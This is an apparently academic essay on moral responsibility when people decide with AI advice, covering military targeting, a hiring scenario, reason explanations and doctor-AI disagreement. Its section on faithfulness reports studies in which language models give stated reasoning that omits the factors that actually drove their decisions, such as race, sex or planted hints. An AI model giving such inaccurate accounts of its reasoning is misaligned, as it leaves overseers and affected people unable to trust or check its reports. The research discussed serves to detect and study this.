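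The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven recommended the school as a target, who approved the strike, or what that person knew. Amodei's statement that a human decides is about authority. It would also be true of the person watching the light bulb, so it does not establish whether the human was able to decide well.

Wood (2026) argues that an AI targeting adviser can leave people with less control than a weapon that selects its own targets. Someone who deploys an autonomous anti-tank weapon must think beforehand about where and when to use it, what its sensors might mistake for a tank, and who else may be nearby. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending" because it carries out what the person has decided. An AI adviser gives advice before the person has formed a view, and people may come to trust it more than themselves.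 The adviser then becomes "will-offloading", even if a human makes every choice to strike.

Wood accepts that good design and training can prevent this, and considers the objection that commanders also set the parameters of an adviser. He replies that an adviser is different in kind because the human gets involved only after the machine has given its answer. That seems too strong, since a commander could plan the use of an adviser as carefully as the use of a weapon. The more convincing worry is that commanders may take less care over the parameters if they expect someone else to check each target, while the person checking expects the commander to have chosen a reliable system. The same split arises between the programmers and the commanders.

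Soldiers do not always defer to AI advice, though. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films of a possible threat and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some films carried labels imitating those of an AI system, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. The researchers suggest the cadets trusted their own eyes. An officer reviewing a name on a list has no comparable view of the target, so the result is only mildly reassuring about systems like Lavender.

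### A gap in control

Tracing assumes that responsibility gaps are real and that good design can prevent them. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that there are no such gaps and that the real fault is a gap in control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, set out the argument in steps:

1. A responsibility gap would exist if an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human was open to blame for it.
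2. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it to someone.
3. Nobody can have a reason to do the impossible.
4. So wherever blame is fitting, it must be possible to attribute it, and a responsibility gap cannot exist.

They think people believe in gaps because they overlook two possibilities. The harm may have been an accident, for which blame is not fitting, or someone further away may be indirectly to blame. In their example, a machine injures a worker at a factory whose safety officers and managers never put crucial safety measures in place. Those officers and managers have no excuse, even though the staff running the machine do.

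The argument works against the definition in its first step, but it is less effective against the weaker claim that responsibility *seems* called for when nobody meets its conditions. That can certainly happen, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would say the appearance is misleading. Suppose everyone behind Herbert's software took reasonable care and it still discriminated against April. On Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's view, she has suffered an accident, much like Berta's natural disaster. Baum, Mantel and colleagues reject that comparison. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* likewise rejects "deflationism", the view that the gap is a false problem.

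Their positive proposal is more useful for decisions made with AI advice. An agent has a *control gap* when its actual control falls short of the moral control it ought to have or imitate. Moral control is responsiveness to moral reasons. They measure the shortfall by risk. A drunk driver exposes others to an unacceptable risk, while a sober driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes may not have. The people who build, regulate and supply an artificial agent have a duty to close its control gaps.

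Humans can have control gaps too, as the drunk driver does. Herbert has one if he gets 12 seconds for each application, even on a morning when every decision happens to be right. Looking for control gaps can therefore reveal a problem before it causes harm, whereas the question of blame usually comes up only afterward. An army could check whether its reviewers have enough control before any strike hits a school.

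Minab also shows why it helps to separate two problems that are both called a "responsibility gap". *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes dividing the concept into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The public does not know who was responsible for the strike, but someone may have been. A full investigation could supply the missing knowledge, but it could not give a reviewer control he lacked at the time.

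### Answering without being at fault

Maximilian Kiener's theory of *strict moral answerability* offers another way to deal with harm that is nobody's fault. Answerability is the duty to justify an act when asked. It is strict when it holds regardless of fault, as legal liability does for offences that require neither intention nor negligence. Baum, Kiener and colleagues apply the theory to people who direct AI agents. In their example, the research leader has given her correspondence software careful instructions and reviewed its work, but it exposes a colleague's confidential draft in a way that nobody could have foreseen. She is not to blame, but she still owes that colleague an answer.

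She could justify what she did by showing that it was not wrong, or excuse it by admitting that it was wrong but showing that blaming her would be unfair. She might also show that guarding against this kind of harm was not part of her role, or that the software did not cause it. If none of these is true, she can acknowledge the harm or apologise. Blaming her is appropriate only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse.

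The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and nobody has that opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that an opportunity to take precautions also counts, because taking precautions against a kind of harm is a way of responding to the reasons against it. The research leader had no chance to prevent this particular leak, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions against leaks in general.

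This is a good reply when the person could have taken precautions. Baum, Kiener and colleagues have in mind someone who writes the software's instructions and can revise them. Herbert may have had no say in which software the company bought, what it reads or how many applications he gets. Holding him strictly answerable for all of that would make him a moral crumple zone. He should answer for what he could have done, such as asking what the ranking left out, and the directors should answer for the rest.

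The theory allows for this, because Baum, Kiener and colleagues deny that more responsibility for one person means less for the others. Herbert, the directors and the developer can each owe April a full answer for their own part. She does not first have to prove that any of them was negligent, which would be hard from outside the company. For the same reason, the families in Minab would be entitled to an account from those who planned and approved the strike, whether or not an investigation finds fault.

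An account does not compensate April, and Baum, Kiener and colleagues leave open who should pay. It may also not satisfy her if she thinks someone deserves her resentment. But when nobody is at fault, strict answerability gives her more than Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do, and it is compatible with their proposed duty to close control gaps beforehand. The quality of Herbert's answer will depend on what he knew. If he can say only that the software ranked her fourth, he may have an excuse, but he has hardly justified the decision to her. It is disputed whether he would need the software's own reasons to justify it.

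## Does responsibility survive advice that contradicts the person?

Baum and colleagues think that Herbert does need the software's reasons. They argue that a person who decides with advice must have an explanation of the advice when deciding, and that without one the person will often not be responsible for the result. They apply the epistemic condition to two versions of Herbert's story, one in which he trusts a biased ranking and one in which he disagrees with it.

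### The trusted ranking

In the simpler version, Herbert drops April on the recommendation of the biased system, whose accreditation gave him good reason to trust it. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person is directly responsible for an act under a description only if they are in a position to know that the description fits.
2. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April's application. Without an explanation of the ranking, he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her.
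3. So he is not directly responsible for discriminating against her.
4. He would be indirectly responsible if his ignorance were his own fault, but he had good reason to trust the system.
5. So he is not responsible for discriminating against her, although he may be responsible for rejecting her.

An explanation would give Herbert the knowledge he lacks. If it showed that April's race and sex had lowered her rank, he would know that following the ranking would be discriminatory. A biased system may instead rely on stand-ins for race, such as her university, hobbies and postcode. Baum and colleagues think seeing these in an explanation should still make him suspicious. He might recognise a historically Black university or a mainly Black neighbourhood, and check how the system ranks similar applicants. He could not be certain, but he would know that following the recommendation "may very well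 be discriminatory", and they treat that as enough knowledge.

The fourth step is the easiest to doubt. Accreditation is a good reason to trust a system in general, but Herbert could also read April's application. If he never opened it, his ignorance is partly his own doing, since reading it might have shown him that her rank made no sense. The argument is more convincing if he read it with ordinary care and saw nothing odd.

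### The contested shortlist

In the other version, Herbert reads the ten leading applications himself and puts April in his top three. She has more relevant experience than most and excellent grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language, and has worked abroad. The system then recommends three other people without explanation.

The system may have a fault or a bias. Or it may have detected that applicants with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, so that facts which each seem to favour April together count against her. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive, so it is reasonable for him to doubt his own view. Baum and colleagues argue:

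1. Herbert has no access to the system's reasons, so he cannot tell whether he or the system is mistaken.
2. He therefore cannot settle the disagreement reasonably, and either choice would be arbitrary.
3. If his choice is arbitrary, he cannot guide it towards his goal of finding the best candidate.
4. He also does not know what he would be doing under the descriptions that matter. Dropping April might wrong her, and keeping her might harm the company.
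5. So he is not directly responsible for the decision, whichever way it goes.

They add that the disagreement would be just as much of an obstacle if Herbert wanted to damage the company by hiring someone unsuitable, because he could not tell which choice would do so.

Someone might reply that such disagreements are too rare to matter. Baum and colleagues answer with a dilemma:

1. If the system agrees with Herbert, or his own reasons are conclusive, he will choose what he would have chosen anyway, so the advice is pointless.
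2. If the system disagrees and his reasons are not conclusive, the unexplained advice removes his responsibility.
3. So unexplained advice is either pointless or removes the responsibility that the company kept a person in the process to bear.

If the dilemma holds, an employer cannot make an opaque system acceptable just by having a manager approve its results. But the dilemma's first two premises are open to challenge.

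### What track records can settle

Herbert might ask which of them is usually right. Suppose that each applicant either belongs on the shortlist or does not, that the system judges this correctly 80 per cent of the time and Herbert 70 per cent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 applicants, the results would be:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert right | 56 | 14 |
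| Herbert wrong | 24 | 6 |

Herbert and the system disagree about 38 applicants, and the system is right about 24 of them, or 63 per cent. If he had no other information, Herbert would have a reason to follow the system, so his choice would not be arbitrary.

Baum and colleagues concede that a track record can reduce the problem, but argue that the person's and the system's records may be equally good, and that a record is hard to establish for a task like finding the best applicant. The second point is fair for hiring, because a company seldom learns how the people it rejected would have performed. It is weaker in parts of medicine, where later tests often show whether the doctor or the system read a scan correctly.

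The track record of 63 per cent is also an average over all applicants, and a system with a good average can still be wrong about most of the Black women it assesses. Herbert could therefore have a sensible, non-arbitrary reason to follow the system and still not know whether he was discriminating, which the epistemic condition requires him to know.

### Choosing under uncertainty

Even if both records were equally good, one mistake might be worse than the other. If Herbert can add a fourth person to the shortlist, he should keep April when the odds are even, because a wasted interview is less serious than denying her a fair chance at the job. The choice is harder if the company insists on three names, because April would take someone else's place. Herbert can also ask April about her plans, or look up how long people with similar careers have stayed.

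The saboteur case counts against the argument. If Herbert picks someone in the hope of ruining the company, and it works, he is surely to blame, although he could not have known it would work. Similarly, a person who loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at someone and pulls the trigger does not know it will fire. They are still responsible if the victim dies, because they knew the risk.

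Baum and colleagues themselves accept that awareness of a risk is enough for responsibility when an explanation mentions April's university and postcode. In the contested shortlist, Herbert already knows that such systems can have hidden biases, and this one has just left out a Black woman whom he rated highly. This is a weaker warning than an explanation would give, and whether it is strong enough is a matter of degree that depends on what else he knows. But an unexplained disagreement does not automatically leave him too ignorant to be responsible.

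### What agreement adds

The dilemma's first premise also fails if the system's mistakes are unrelated to Herbert's. In the table, they agree about 62 applicants and are right about 56 of them, or 90 per cent. Herbert alone had a 70 per cent chance of being right, so agreement should make him considerably more confident. He might choose the same person but cancel a further round of interviews and spend the time on the 38 applicants they disagree about.

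The system's agreement is worth much less if it makes the same mistakes as the person it advises, as a system trained on that person's past decisions might. Its agreement would then reassure them when they ought to be worried.

### Responsibility for handling the disagreement

Even if the argument about the contested shortlist succeeds and Herbert is not responsible for discriminating against April, he still knows that he is dropping someone from his own top three because an unexplained ranking left her out. He can be responsible for doing that, by the method of descriptions that Baum and colleagues use.

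April could reasonably ask whether he reread her application, whether he tried to find out what the system had detected, and whether he told anyone about his doubts. What someone in his position should do is a separate question, but he cannot say he had nothing to decide. If he did all he could in the time available, he has an excuse for a bad result, but the excuse does not remove all his responsibility. He might even deserve credit for his care.

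### How contrary advice can preserve accountability

Before he saw the ranking, Herbert did not know that people with April's strengths might soon leave. After the advice contradicted him, he still knew everything he had known before. It would be odd if a sign that he might be wrong made him less responsible.

Baum and colleagues could reply that he has lost his justified confidence. Even misleading evidence against a belief can destroy someone's knowledge. But a warning usually increases responsibility. Suppose a passenger says she may have seen a child behind the car, and the driver reverses anyway. The driver is more to blame than one who received no warning, even though the passenger did not explain what she saw.

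The point is clearer if Herbert has the bias. He reads April's application, undervalues it without noticing why, and leaves her off his list. The system puts her in its top three and gives no explanation. As in the contested shortlist, Herbert cannot tell whether he or the system is mistaken. If unexplained disagreement removed his responsibility, the system's correct recommendation would mean he was not responsible for his own prejudice, which is very hard to believe.

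The natural reply is that Herbert can examine his own reasons even if he cannot examine the system's, and the disagreement gives him cause to look at his own again. This is a good reply, but accepting it means accepting that a person can sometimes meet the epistemic condition without an explanation of the advice.

Contrary advice can therefore preserve accountability by leading a person to a reason they missed. Herbert may find one just by rereading April's covering letter. The disagreement also makes him aware that he is making a choice, which a manager who agrees with every recommendation may hardly notice. If the company recorded Herbert's first ranking, April or a panel can ask him to justify changing it, but if he never shared that ranking, nobody else will know that he and the system disagreed.

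All this depends on Herbert having the time and skill to reconsider. If he has 12 seconds for each application, contrary advice will leave him in doubt with no way to resolve it, and his position will be much as Baum and colleagues describe. If the system often disagrees for no good reason, its disagreement will also stop being much of a warning. Experiments can show whether people reconsider or simply defer to the advice.

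### Overruling, switching and having no prior view

Herbert's responsibility depends on whether he formed a view early enough to disagree with the system's advice, and on what he does about any disagreement. We assume throughout that the system gives no explanation.

If he overrules the system and keeps April, the decision rests on his own reasons, which he can inspect and state. If she leaves after four months, the company can ask why he set the recommendation aside. He is to blame only if he could have discovered the risk, for example by asking about her plans.

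If he changes his decision to follow the system and drops April, he is acting on reasons he has never seen. He can explain why he deferred to the system, but not what was wrong with her. The argument about inaccessible reasons is strongest here, because he gave up a judgement he could have defended.

If he sees the ranking before he reads any application, there may be no disagreement to notice. Without the ranking, he might have placed April second, but nobody will find out. If he then reads her application and agrees with her low rank, he cannot easily tell whether the ranking influenced his judgement. The bias and the harm to April are the same as in the contested shortlist, but he has had less warning, so more of the responsibility belongs to whoever decided to show him the ranking first.

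Kozlovski considers the trusted ranking and concludes that Herbert is not responsible for the discrimination in any of the three senses. Herbert lacks the knowledge that accountability requires. He cannot explain why the system discriminated, so he is effectively a messenger. And the decision does not show that he is prejudiced, because it does not express his values. This seems right about the discrimination, but Herbert also chose to rely on the system, and he can answer for that. The verdicts are easier to state if they keep his reliance on the system separate from the judgement of April:

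| What Herbert does | Attributability | Answerability | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrules the system | The judgement of April is his own | He can justify keeping her, and should explain why he rejected the advice | He is accountable for the choice, including mistakes that reasonable checking would have revealed |
| Switches to its recommendation | The choice to defer is his, but the judgement of April is not | He can explain why he deferred, but not what counted against her | He is accountable for how he handled the disagreement, and for discriminating only if he had enough warning |
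| Relies on it without a prior view | Only his reliance on the system is his | He can explain why he relied on it | He is usually not accountable for discriminating, but may be for relying on it carelessly |

### Reason explanations

When Herbert switches, he does not know the system's reasons for rejecting April. Baum and colleagues want systems to supply them through *reason explanations*, the kind people give when they justify a choice or argue about one. Such an explanation cites the system's motivating reasons, meaning the information that helped determine its output, so Baum and colleagues need not assume that the system is aware of anything. The information may be false. If the system has recorded two years' experience for April when she has six, Herbert needs to see the mistaken figure.

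That mistake would create a *disagreement of fact*, in which Herbert and the system represent the world differently. They could also have a *disagreement of relation*, in which they start from the same facts but treat them differently. They might give a fact different weights, or only one of them might treat it as a reason at all.

Baum and colleagues illustrate this with a story in which April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the Yale degree's value and as evidence that April lacks integrity. Herbert, who is unscrupulous in this version, agrees that the degree no longer counts. But he counts the bribe in April's favour, because a rich and well-connected family could be useful to the company.

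A *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have changed the result, for example that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. Herbert could not tell from this whether the bribe counted against her or only stopped her degree from counting in her favour, and he agrees with one of those judgements but not the other. A reason explanation would therefore list which facts counted for and against her, which strengthened, weakened or cancelled others, and how much each reason weighed. It would begin with the few reasons that mattered most and give more detail on request.

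With this information, Herbert could be accountable for his decision, and answerable for it, because he could cite the reasons he accepted. The decision might still be bad. The unscrupulous Herbert could read the explanation, shortlist April for her family's connections, and deserve all the blame.

Many modern systems contain nothing that a person could read as a reason. Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler system that gives much the same recommendations for similar applicants, and taking the reasons from that. A technique called LIME already does something like this by fitting a simple model to the original system's behaviour around a single case and highlighting the features that mattered most. Baum and colleagues point out that people's explanations of their own actions also simplify a far more complicated process.

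Kozlovski reports a concern that such a second model may give a plausible story instead of the original system's reasons. His worry about false precision also applies to lists of reasons, so ranking them roughly might be more honest than giving exact weights. Even learning that no single factor mattered much could help Herbert, because he would then know he had not overlooked one decisive fact.

### Whether explanations are necessary or sufficient

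Filippo Santoni de Sio sees explainability as a useful part of a wider strategy for dealing with responsibility gaps. But in a passage that Kozlovski quotes, he calls it "neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition" for closing them.

He is clearly right that an explanation is not enough. Baum and colleagues accept that it may not make Herbert suspicious if nobody has taught him that hiring systems can discriminate through stand-ins for race. Herbert also needs time to read the explanation and the authority to act on it. Santoni de Sio distinguishes four kinds of responsibility gap. According to 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, one of them concerns whether the people who design and use AI are aware of its effects on society and of their own role. An explanation of April's rank would do little to close that gap.

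Whether explanations are necessary is more controversial. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), the philosopher Uwe Peters argues that scientists can take appropriate responsibility for what AI systems do in research, even when they cannot follow the systems' inner workings. He also argues that his opponent overlooks how opaque human thinking is.

Baum and colleagues describe explanations as one good way to secure responsibility, and in some settings the best or only way. They also make a stronger claim, that in many disagreements a person whose reasons are inconclusive can be directly responsible *only* with a suitable explanation. Herbert is a counterexample if he overrules the system on grounds he can defend. If he switches to the system's recommendation, their claim is much more plausible, at least for answerability, because he cannot tell April what counted against her without some access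 to what the system counted against her.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation helps Herbert only if it cites what produced the recommendation. Language models can easily write something that looks like a reason explanation, and many write a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it correctly describes what led to the output.

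Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out four requirements for explanations in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Each stated step should affect the answer, the answer should depend on the stated reasoning, the explanation should include every critical cause, and the reasoning should meet appropriate standards, such as those of logic. They argue that chains of thought often fail to meet these requirements. In one experiment they cite, researchers put a suggested answer into the question. Models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Barez and colleagues mention a criticism that such experiments can exaggerate the problem.

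The greatest danger for April is that the explanation on Herbert's screen leaves out her race, even if every reason it gives is true and relevant. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found such omissions when they asked language models to screen real résumés with varied signals of each candidate's race and sex. When they added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, even though the instructions warned against bias. They examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and the model's written reasoning did not mention either factor in any of them.

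The models favoured Black and female candidates, the opposite of the bias in April's story. Herbert has the same problem whichever group loses, because he would see only neutral reasons. Affiliation with a historically Black college also affected decisions. Baum and colleagues hoped that such a detail would make Herbert suspicious, but it can do so only if the explanation includes it.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched more systematically for unstated influences. They used a language model to propose factors that might matter, then created pairs of applications that differed in one factor. They tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions, and flagged a factor if it shifted decisions and the model cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. In hiring, most effects they found were between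 3 and 5 percentage points.

One pair of loan applications shows that a relevant reason can mislead. The finances were identical, but one applicant had a minority religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application, citing the ratio of debt to income, and approved the other, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A loan officer who read only one of the explanations would see a sensible argument about a real fact, but couldn't tell that the ratio had been given a different weight in the other case.

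A model's mention of a factor does not always show whether that factor affected its decision. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed applicants' demographics far more often than the other models, but in loan decisions it described them as irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that some unstated factors may be legitimate, and that their paired applications may sometimes have differed in unintended ways.

Other research gives a more favourable picture. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had other language models predict the answers of 18 models, with and without the explanations, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Their measure is:

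gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, for example, the gain would be 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33 per cent. The models' gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped slightly more than explanations by other models that gave the same answer, which suggests that models have some special access to what drives their answers.

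However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the related case wrong. The average gain was 43 per cent for diabetes cases but only 6 per cent for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

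Other studies give some grounds for optimism. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar prediction test with both people and language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit an input so that their own answer would change, and their success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found no such clear trend among commercial models.

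These results are compatible with the evidence on hiring. A factor that changes four decisions in a hundred has little effect on how well an observer can predict a model's decisions overall, so an explanation can omit it and still be informative on average. But if April's was one of those four decisions, the explanation omitted the factor that changed the outcome. Herbert can reasonably use the stated reasons as leads to check, such as the claim that people with April's background soon leave. He should not treat the absence of race from those reasons as evidence that it played no part.

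Employers cannot simply look up how faithful a model's explanations are. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of tests. Herbert also could not find a bias of this size by resubmitting April's application under another name, because most applications would get the same result and a single change might be chance. Arcuschin and colleagues tested each factor on between 766 and 2,500 applications. Probably only the company or its supplier could run a test that large, so if neither does, Herbert's ignorance of the bias may be their fault and not his.

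## Deferring, overruling, or asking a second person

An adviser's stated reasons may leave out the one that mattered, so asking for more reasons will not always settle a disagreement, and the person still has to act. Writers on medical AI have discussed three policies for a doctor who disagrees with the system. She can *defer*, adopting the system's answer in place of her own, make the final decision herself and overrule the system when she thinks it is wrong, or ask another doctor.

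Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, test all three policies on an invented case. A 75-year-old comes to an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. A scan shows a small clot in one of the minor arteries of the lung. As many as 30 per cent of people with an untreated lung clot die, and the standard treatment is an anticoagulant, a drug that keeps clots from growing but makes bleeding more likely. But a clot this small may not need treatment, and clinical guidelines allow the doctor discretion.

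In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as human doctors. PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulants. Dr Parker, an experienced doctor, would rather give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient is stable and, after bad experiences, worries about taking anticoagulants.

### Deferring to a better judge

The argument for deferring to AI extends what doctors already do. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt the opinion of a specialist, who knows more and makes fewer mistakes. Bjerring and Busch (2021) argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that, for the same reason, the specialist should adopt the opinion of an AI system that outperforms them in the same ways.

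They limit the obligation to systems that are more accurate, more reliable and better informed than human doctors, which they assume will eventually exist. Other considerations can override it, such as a doctor's practical know-how or a patient's right to refuse AI diagnosis. They also argue that following an opaque system conflicts with the ideal of doctor and patient deciding together, and accept that this conflict might be a reason to give up the obligation.

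Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, go even less far. They imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that disagree about a possible skin cancer, each with similar confidence. Deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice", they write in a passage quoted by Pozzi and colleagues, because developers have probably trained and validated the algorithm on the opinions of several experts. But their main claim is that using such algorithms involves trade-offs. They warn in their conclusion, reproduced in Econsalut's *Trade-offs in algorithmic clinical decision making* (2020), that deferring blurs who is accountable and exposes patients to risk. Neither paper tells doctors to defer whenever they disagree with a machine.

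Neither argument justifies Dr Parker in choosing the full dose either. PE-TER is no better than a human doctor, and it has less information about this patient than she does. That extra information can matter a great deal. Bjerring and Busch cite a system that made errors on 5.5 per cent of retinal scans, compared with 6.7 and 6.8 per cent for the two best specialists. The gap shrank considerably when the doctors could also use the patient's history and clinical notes.

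Joseph Raz's theory of authority gives deference a more general basis. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which is mainly about law and government, Raz argued that someone normally has authority over you if following their directives would help you act on the reasons that already apply to you better than weighing those reasons yourself would. Such a directive replaces your own weighing instead of adding one more reason to it. If two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, but each accepts her ruling only if they agree with it, they have not accepted her authority. Pozzi and colleagues quote Arnon Keren's similar definition of authority over belief, in which an authority's word gives people a reason to disregard other evidence they may have.

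People can make worse decisions by combining their own judgement with a system's advice than by simply following the advice. In the earlier example, the system was right about 80 applicants in 100 and Herbert was right about 70. He can get more than 80 right only if the system is wrong in more than half of the cases where he overrules it.

On some tasks, doctors are usually wrong when they overrule AI advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from images of the ear and could revise each one after seeing an AI recommendation. Their first diagnosis differed from the recommendation in 499 cases. They accepted the recommendation in 395 of these cases, and 96 per cent of the resulting diagnoses were right. When they rejected it, they were right only 32 per cent of the time.

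These figures imply that clinicians who never changed their minds would have been right in at most 46 of the 499 disagreements. The actual clinicians, who accepted some recommendations and rejected others, were right in 412. If they had always deferred, they would have been right in between 379 and 450, so it is unclear whether being selective helped. Unlike Dr Parker's question, these questions had right answers, and clinicians answered them from images.

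Raz's theory also allows an exception when an authority makes a *clear* mistake, which need not be a large one. If someone adding up thirty numbers is out by thousands, nobody will notice without redoing the sum. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong. Dr Parker may have spotted something similar. In Pozzi and colleagues' account, PE-TER compares her patient with others who were stable and healthy overall, and who did best on a full dose. If she knows this, she can see without recalculating anything that the comparison is doubtful for a patient with kidney disease and a history of bleeding. A doctor who defers without watching for such mistakes responds to reasons only at the level of policy.

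Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, argue that AI cannot be an authority in medicine because it finds statistical correlations, while medicine also looks for causes. Raz's test is about results, so this objection is weak against a system that only reads scans, but stronger against one that recommends treatment. If doctors tended to give the full dose to fitter patients, who would have done well anyway, PE-TER could wrongly attribute those patients' good outcomes to the drug.

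### Keeping the last word

Official guidance mostly favours letting the doctor overrule the AI. Pozzi and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and similar guidance from the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association. Several cardiologists and patients interviewed for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (2026) also thought that doctors should always check the system's results and overrule them if necessary.

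One argument for this policy is that a person has to answer for the decision. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) holds that clinicians cannot pass their accountability to a tool that is incapable of ethical judgement. That seems right, but it shows only that Dr Parker must answer for the final decision, not that she should decide as she would have before seeing the advice.

Pozzi and colleagues complain that the guidance does not say when overruling is appropriate. It therefore does little to stop a doctor from rejecting a reliable system because she dislikes algorithms. Some of the cardiologists said they would rely on the system if it confirmed their own view, but a doctor who relies on it only when it agrees with her will not learn of her own mistakes from it.

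The best-documented harm from overruling a machine comes from outside medicine. In 2015, five people were seriously injured on the Smiler, a British roller coaster, after a person overrode its computerised safety system. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that there is little research on patients harmed because a doctor wrongly overruled an AI system.

In the lung-clot case, overruling means that Dr Parker monitors the patient and gives no drug. Pozzi and colleagues object that she may then miss a middle option. PE-TER's advice might have prompted her to reconsider and choose a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower risk of bleeding. This is a fair criticism of a doctor who dismisses advice without thinking about it, but not of the guidance, which doesn't stop a doctor with the power to overrule from adjusting her plan instead.

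The authority to overrule an AI tool may not be enough to give a clinician meaningful control. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst after an AI tool has flagged it as highly suspicious. To overrule the tool, the endocrinologist has to document and justify the decision, reassure the patient and accept any legal risk. If that takes half an hour, a clinician has less control than the right to make the final decision suggests.

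### Asking another doctor

Herbert could have shown April's application to a colleague. Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, turn this into a rule for diagnosis. They start with two doctors who disagree. If both are competent and have the same evidence, each should take the other's opinion as seriously as her own and become less confident. The doctors can then exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they find they need more tests.

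A doctor cannot resolve a disagreement with a machine by exchanging reasons, because it offers none and does not respond to hers. She should not ignore its diagnosis, but she cannot refute it either, so she has to justify her own without knowing what she is arguing against. Kempt and Nagel doubt that tools for interpreting AI will solve this, because the doctor has to read her own assumptions into what those tools show.

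Their *rule of disagreement* therefore requires a second doctor's opinion whenever the system's diagnosis contradicts that of the doctor in charge. If the system confirms her diagnosis, she can go ahead. The rule saves labour while ensuring that only people bear responsibility. In German breast-cancer screening, for example, a second expert always checks the first doctor's diagnosis. Under the rule, a system could do the routine checking, and the second expert would be called in only when the system and the first doctor disagreed.

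Kempt and Nagel support the rule with an analogy. A doctor asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees but dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think the doctor may not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. This seems too strict. The diagnosis is still good evidence, and the doctor could adopt it and take responsibility for doing so. But she can no longer ask the colleague to explain it, which limits how well she can justify it to the patient.

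One might also doubt that human second opinions involve an exchange of reasons. A doctor who stops a radiologist in the corridor may get a quick "looks fine to me" and rely on the radiologist's reputation. Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that many second opinions are informal. They could reply that the radiologist, unlike the machine, can give reasons if asked. But if doctors never ask, they can justify their decisions hardly any better with a human second opinion than with a machine's.

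The rule saves work only if the system's diagnosis conflicts with the doctor's less often than doctors now seek second opinions. In the ear study, the first diagnosis conflicted with the system's in 38 per cent of cases, so a second doctor would often be needed.

Pozzi and colleagues mainly object that the rule turns AI into a "confirmation machine". A doctor and a system can agree for different reasons and both be wrong. They argue that since we don't know which of them is right, demanding a justification only when the two disagree is unwarranted. That conclusion goes too far, because when a question has one right answer, disagreement guarantees that somebody has made a mistake and agreement does not.

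The rule misses more when the doctor and the system make the same mistakes. Suppose a doctor gets 70 out of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses right and a system gets 80 right. The table compares the case where their mistakes are unrelated with the worst case, where the doctor is wrong whenever the system is.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Fully shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements, which go to a second doctor | 38 | 10 |
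| The doctor's mistakes among them | 24 | 10 |
| The doctor's mistakes that the system confirms | 6 | 20 |

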